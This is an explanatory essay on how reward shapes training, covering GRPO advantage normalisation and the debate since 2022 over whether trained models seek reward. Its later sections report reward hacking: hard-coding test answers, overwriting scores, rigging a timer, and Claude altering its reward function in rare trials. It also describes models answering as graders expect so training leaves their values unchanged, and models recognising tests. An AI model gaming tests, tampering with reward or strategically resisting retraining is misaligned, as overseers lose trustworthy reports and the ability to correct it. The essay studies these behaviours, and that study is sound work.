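The credit assignment problem is only partly solved. If a 1,000-token answer is wrong because of one faulty step, a single score for the whole answer penalizes the sound steps too. The program has to compare many answers before it can distinguish the faulty step from the sound ones.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described one widely used method in its 2025 report on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1*. In group relative policy optimisation, the model produces several answers to the same question, and the program scores each one. For mathematics, the score can depend on whether the final answer is correct. The program then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

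advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the tokens in that answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The group's mean reward is the baseline, so the program does not need a separate critic to predict the reward. This also gives each question its own baseline, which reward-modulated STDP needed to learn several tasks at once.

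Here are the advantages for four answers, with and without the division:

| Scores | After subtracting the mean | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | +5, +5, −5, −5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | +0.01, +0.01, −0.01, −0.01 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

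Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the slope of the first answer's log probability with respect to one weight is 0.2. If the program only subtracts the mean, the first answer changes this weight by 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001. Multiplying all the scores by ten increases the change to 0.01. If the program also divides by the standard deviation, the change is 0.002 with either set of scores. In practice the two changes differ slightly, because programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by 0.

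The two operations correspond to the two roles reward could have in the brain. Subtracting the mean produces a signed teaching signal. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies that signal by a positive number, so it modifies the learning rate. Diederen and colleagues tested similar scaling in people, where an error counted for less when rewards varied widely.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and colleagues argued that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and earns 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If four answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the updates. If only one is right, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the division triples them. The researchers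 recommended subtracting the mean but not dividing, so in their version the scale of the reward again affects the size of the updates.

Making a reward ten times as large does not necessarily make learning ten times as fast. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's update by a running measure of the recent size of its gradient. If every gradient is ten times as large from the start, the measure is too, so the steps stay nearly the same size. But a larger reward can still change the result of training. Many programs add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. If the rewards grow tenfold without normalisation and the penalty does not, the penalty counts for a tenth as much relative to the reward, and the model can move further from the earlier version to increase its reward.

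The size of a reward does not by itself determine how fast a model learns. Four answers that score 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 can produce updates as large as those from two right answers and two wrong ones. Four answers that each score 10 receive the most reward of any group in the table, but their advantages are all 0.

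## The dispute over what reward does to a trained AI system, 2022 to 2026

During training, reward helps determine how a model's weights change. Whether the trained model then tries to get reward is a separate question, which AI safety researchers have argued about since 2022. A model that tries to get reward might take control of whatever delivers it, a behavior researchers call wireheading. Olds and Milner's rats did something similar when they kept pressing the lever that stimulated their brains.

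### Turner's trash-collecting robot

Alex Turner wrote a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory while believing, as most of the field did, that trained agents try to maximise reward. He rejected that view in July 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce one. His main example goes like this:

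1. A person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press delivers reward, which Turner renames the "cognition-updater" to strip the word of its pleasant associations.
2. Just before each press, the robot's network has been processing trash, cans and arm movements. The update makes the robot more likely to grab trash when it sees some.
3. The robot later learns that pressing the button causes an update.
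4. It considers pressing the button itself, and correctly predicts that this would make it press the button more often in future.
5. It evaluates that plan with the computations that training has built, which are about trash. Training has never strengthened a preference for being updated, so the prediction gives the robot no reason to press.

Turner adds that the robot has a reason not to press the button, since it would put away less trash if it came to care about updates.

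The fifth step assumes that the robot did not press the button during training. Suppose pressing brings a reward of 10 and tidying brings 1, but the robot presses on only 0.1% of trials. With a policy gradient, the reward of 10 can affect the weights only on trials when the robot presses. There is a 61% chance that it never presses in 500 trials. If it does press, the large reward makes it more likely to press again. Turner accepts this, and advises keeping the button away from the robot until the robot can predict what pressing would do.

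Some learning algorithms are proven to find the policy with the most reward, but only if they try every action often enough. Turner writes that if people met this condition, their own learning would force them to cross the world for cocaine. A real robot could not meet it, because trying every action would soon destroy the robot.

Turner concludes that if reward does not describe what the trained system will want, designers should ask which computations a given reward will strengthen, instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise. Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with him, gave similar advice in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*: "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

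Turner has since narrowed the essay's claims. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it, because it does not hold for policy gradients in general. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the world, including Williams's REINFORCE.

### What shard theory took from human learning

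Turner illustrates the process with the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as "The pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts are about reward, so the person mostly comes to care about pizza and friends. Someone who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might come to care about reward instead.

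Shard theory takes its mechanism from this picture of people: reward strengthens computations that were recently active. It also draws on the observation that people who learn this way mostly do not devote their lives to stimulating their own reward circuitry, or wireheading. Turner argues that this is because they first learn to care about other things, such as dogs, and wireheading would conflict with those values.

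The mechanism needs a signed teaching signal, one that can weaken a tendency as well as strengthen it. If someone buys pizza on a full stomach and feels ill, Turner expects the person to learn not to buy pizza when mostly full. A signal that only set the rate of Hebbian learning, like the one the LessWrong reader described under Udell's post, could not by itself weaken the tendency to buy pizza in that situation, or teach a rat to avoid a lever that brings a shock.

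This uncertainty does not arise for artificial networks, because programmers choose the update rule. One defender of Turner's essay described the reward in REINFORCE as a multiplier on the learning rate. That is arithmetically correct, but when the rule subtracts a baseline, the multiplier can be negative, which makes it a signed teaching signal. The description also makes Turner's conclusion seem more obvious than it is, since nobody expects a program to want a high learning rate. Turner's argument does not depend on this description, because the errors used to train an image classifier are also signed, and few people expect the classifier to want small errors.

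So if the reader were right about the brain, Turner's account of policy-gradient training could still be correct, but people would no longer be good evidence for it.

The human evidence has other weaknesses. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented that human brains do much besides searching for behaviour that earns reward, and that the fear of death and the wish for one's children to succeed do not look like products of reinforcement. Another critic pointed out that children are born inclined to want roughly what their parents want, so rewarding a child is a poor guide to rewarding a machine without those inclinations. Turner himself thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. By his own definition, a reward optimizer would make the same choice, at least if pleasure and reward are the same thing in the brain, which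 he doubts.

### Programs that plan for reward

Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans by considering every computable model of its world, would maximise reward, but he doubts that any real training method leads to something like it. The writer Gwern Branwen replied by pointing to an existing program, AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play Go and chess. AlphaZero searches through possible future moves and uses a trained network to estimate how good the resulting positions are.

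AlphaZero's reward depends on winning, not on the margin. If one move gives a 95% chance of winning by a point and another gives a 90% chance of winning by thirty, the first has the higher expected reward. Branwen noted that such programs give up territory or pieces to make a win safer. Turner answered that most of the program's skill does not come from searching directly over reward, and that the trained network may favour things that accompanied reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. But as Branwen said, a longer search corrects such errors because it reaches more final positions, where the result is known.

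Branwen's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. A program that plans over predicted reward does pursue that reward, to the extent that its predictions are accurate. However, AlphaZero's reward is a win under the rules of the game. It models the board but not the computer that records the reward, so it cannot plan to tamper with the record, although a planner that also modeled the computer could.

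Branwen also argued that the claim fails even if it excludes planners, because a policy gradient can train a network that learns to pursue reward by itself. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and the better lever sometimes changes. A simple network that has learned to pull the left lever keeps pulling it after the right lever becomes better, until further training corrects it. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input can switch after a few failures, even with its weights fixed.

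For example, suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the network's activity corresponds to 99% confidence that the levers have not swapped. Each unrewarded pull multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The odds are 64 to 99 after three unrewarded pulls and 256 to 99 after four, so the network should switch after the fourth. Miconi and colleagues' networks, which also received the last reward as an input, adapted similarly within an episode.

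This is a good reason not to infer what a trained network does from the algorithm that trained it. But it does not show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the whole task is to pull the rewarded lever. To test that, an experimenter would have to separate getting reward from doing the task, for instance by offering reward for something other than pulling the lever.

### Selection for high reward

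Christiano's main objection was that a model with a good understanding of its situation can choose actions because it expects them to bring reward. Such a policy will tend to earn more reward than one that simply tries to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to favour it over time.

Turner had anticipated part of this. He wrote that evolution selected for genes that spread but did not produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training equally favours robots that seek reward, the goal or red objects.

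But reward rarely matches the task so exactly. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the comments that a model trained on human ratings can almost always score slightly better by working out what the rater will score highest. Suppose a model mostly follows a policy of doing the task well, which scores 0.90 on average, but on 1% of trials follows a policy of pleasing the rater, which scores 0.93. If each update multiplies a policy's share by e^(0.1 × score), and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 1, the second policy catches up after about 1,500 updates. A small but consistent advantage is enough for the higher-scoring policy to catch up, provided that the model sometimes follows it to begin with.

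Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, replied that other things may not be equal, because training methods often favour some solutions for reasons besides reward, such as simplicity. He added that a model that already cares about the task might avoid exploring actions that would change its aims, just as people do not drop anvils on their heads to see what happens. Christiano answered that limited exploration would protect a preference for the task only if reward matched the task perfectly in practice.

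Byrnes would have claimed only that a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward, which is weaker than Turner's claim. The selection argument is consistent with this weaker claim, but it undermines Turner's stronger prediction for models that understand how people score them.

A related reply concerns the researchers, who choose algorithms, model sizes and training data, and keep what earns high scores. A later post on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research, argued that because researchers are trying to build systems that maximise reward, a method they have refined for years should produce something closer to a reward maximiser than one picked for a quick experiment. This adds a second round of selection, but the same reply applies to it as to the first, since the robot that researchers keep for its high score may be the one that cares most about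 trash.

### Language models and reward hacking

One LessWrong commenter called Turner's essay harmful, arguing that it applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents that excludes humans and language models. The objection has some force for humans, who often plan with a model of the world. It is too strong for language models, because DeepSeek's method and others like it are policy gradient methods, which Turner's 2023 note covers. Branwen offers a better version of the objection, that a large enough model may have learned to plan regardless of how it was trained.

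The commenter's evidence was reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by unintended means. Turner answered this in a later essay by separating two behaviours that researchers had included under that name since 2016. Suppose a model has to write a function, and its reward depends on passing a set of tests:

| What the model does | Is the function correct? | Does it pass the tests? | Has the model altered the scoring? |
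|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the function | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes in the answers the tests expect | No | Yes | No |
| Overwrites the recorded score | No | No | Yes |

Turner calls the behaviour in the second row specification gaming, which is common. The third row is reward tampering, one form of the reward optimisation his essay was about. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude step by step towards altering its own reward function, Claude altered it in 8 of 33,000 trials.

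The distinction is useful but doesn't settle the matter. Turner's original definition requires that a model get reward without completing the task, and that it would turn down a chance to complete the task for no reward. A model that hard-codes the expected answers meets the first requirement, but ordinary coding tests don't offer the choice needed to check the second. One reader observed that some models seem to want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to scoring well than to doing what the user meant. Another described a model that was told to make a program faster and instead changed the timer to report zero. Readers disagreed about whether the timer was part of the scoring system or just something it measured.

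Even deciding what counts as gaming a test is hard. The model page for *GLM-5.3*, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reports that an automatic check for cheating in one coding benchmark could reject valid programs, so the evaluators had a language model look for cheating instead.

Turner also conceded that he had been wrong in 2022 to assume that a system would learn about reward late in training, after it had come to care about other things. Language models are pretrained on text about reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. That text also includes many stories about clever machines that pursue reward, and the models may imitate those machines. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a model that both chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time, in many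 settings, and tries to influence the reward signal itself.

### Byrnes's several dopamine signals

Turner's pizza story has one reward and one kind of credit assignment. Byrnes had already proposed a more detailed picture of the brain, with three kinds of brief dopamine signal:

- One carries an overall reward prediction error, based on how well things are going for the animal, and trains broad decisions such as whether to go out in the rain.
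- Another carries a local error to a single circuit. In songbirds, fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area project to the song system, but those are the ones that signal errors in the song.
- A third tells a circuit what it should have done. If something hits an animal on the head, this signal teaches it that it should have flinched a moment earlier.

Local signals would reduce the noise that slows learning when every unit receives the same reward. Byrnes compared the problem to a spaceship whose pilot and gunner receive one joint score, so the gunner can get credit for the pilot's good steering. All three signals can strengthen or weaken a response, so they are signed. Byrnes assigned the learning rate mainly to acetylcholine, as Doya had.

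In January 2023 he added a warning that the essay contains important errors, and he has since said that nearly everything in it about neuroanatomy is at least partly wrong. He also no longer believes its account of where the brain gets the prediction in a reward prediction error. He still defends the arguments that a brain would benefit from several training signals, but these concern good design and are not evidence that the signals exist.

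Byrnes's later work keeps the general idea in a different form, dividing the brain into a part that learns from scratch, mainly the cortex, and a part with inborn reactions, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from an inborn reward function. His evidence includes groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and other social behaviour. He also notes that a planning program whose reward is always zero would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice.

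Byrnes also thinks that people judge a plan by the values that past rewards have attached to its parts, not by calculating future reward, so his view does not necessarily contradict Turner's. For example, Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He knows that it would produce intense feelings, but the thought of taking it does not attract him.

Suppose he values cocaine at 0 and a walk at 1. Reading that cocaine would bring a reward of 10 leaves both values almost unchanged, so he goes for the walk. If he took the drug once, with a learning rate of 0.5, the error of +10 would raise its value to 5, and next time he would prefer it. Reward can therefore produce all of his desires without being something he desires. Byrnes still expects a brain-like machine to develop at least a weak desire for reward, as most people do for pleasure, because the concept of "feeling good" can acquire value like any other.

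In a January 2026 revision, he deleted a passage where he had claimed that the brain mixes together things people want for their own sake and things they want as a means. He now considers everything in that passage wrong, confused or redundant. The distinction between these two kinds of wanting matters in this dispute because an agent may seek reward for its own sake or only because reward helps it get something else.

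### Reward as evidence

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, offers another way to separate the signal from the goal. He starts from two requirements for anything in the brain that we might call reward: it should be simple enough to act as an inborn teaching signal, and it should be what the agent is ultimately trying to get. He thinks nothing can meet both.

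If reward is the inborn signal produced by food, sex or injury, then science and love are only means of producing that signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it directly. If reward is instead the achievement of a person's deepest goals, such as proving a theorem, we still have to explain how the person learned those goals, since learning them would also have required a goal.

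His solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value. A pattern of light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is, but seeing that pattern isn't anyone's goal. In the same way, a sweet taste suggests that food is valuable, but the taste is not the value itself. A person who reads that a doughnut has 600 calories may want it less without tasting it, because the label is also evidence. And someone who knows that a reward signal is artificial can disregard it, just as they can disregard an optical illusion.

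TD learning still works on this view, as long as the signal equals basic value on average. Suppose an apple has a basic value of 1 and cake has 0.2. If the apple gives a signal of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, its learned value averages 1. But if the signal tracks sugar and gives 0.6 for the apple and 0.9 for the cake, the learner comes to prefer cake, and more training doesn't correct this. De Font-Reaulx gives a similar example, where the true target is healthy eating and the signal is sugar.

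His proposal also separates the learning rate from the teaching signal. In the Kalman filter, noisier evidence gets a lower learning rate. If the learner's uncertainty is 1, a signal with a noise of 1 gets a learning rate of 0.5, and one with a noise of 99 gets 0.01. An agent that recognised a reward as fake could treat it as almost pure noise and learn almost nothing from it, while still learning normally from the signed errors that other rewards produce.

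De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because doing so would create misleading evidence about its own goal. That holds only if the agent represents basic value separately from the signal and can tell when the signal is misleading. Addiction suggests that even people who know the signal is misleading often fail to act on that knowledge. REINFORCE doesn't separate the two, since its update uses the reward whether or not it is good evidence of anything. A language model might learn the distinction, but its training would still strengthen whatever scored well.

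### Models that reason about their own training

In the third step of Turner's example, the robot understands that reward will change it. Some language models seem to reason similarly.

*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* describes models that sometimes consider how their behaviour will affect later versions of the model, which in some cases they call future versions of themselves. Such a model could treat reward as a means to something else. For example, it might give the answer it expects the grader to want, rather than the one it believes is right, so that training will not change its values.

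This model would earn reward to avoid being changed, much as Turner's robot might avoid the button to keep caring about trash. Its choice would be evidence that it knew reward leads to updates, but not that it wanted reward for its own sake.

The plan could also backfire. Under a method like DeepSeek's, if only the expected answer scores well, training makes every token in that response more likely, including the reasoning that led to the answer. If a model tries to stay honest by giving an answer it believes is wrong, training could make it more likely to give such answers.

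Even if a model wrote out such a plan, its written reasoning might not have caused its answer. The model might be following the plan, or it might have learned to give graders what they expect. Both explanations predict the same answer, although they imply different goals.

OpenAI found similar ambiguity in models that reason at length about how they will be graded. By the end of one reinforcement learning run, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that the researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model could also recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded obeying dangerous instructions.

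Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity to judge whether it was treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, gives little information about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that recognises a test might behave better to earn a good score, to avoid retraining, or because it has learned that tests call for care. To distinguish a desire for reward from the other motives, researchers would have to offer the model reward for leaving a task undone and none for finishing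 it.
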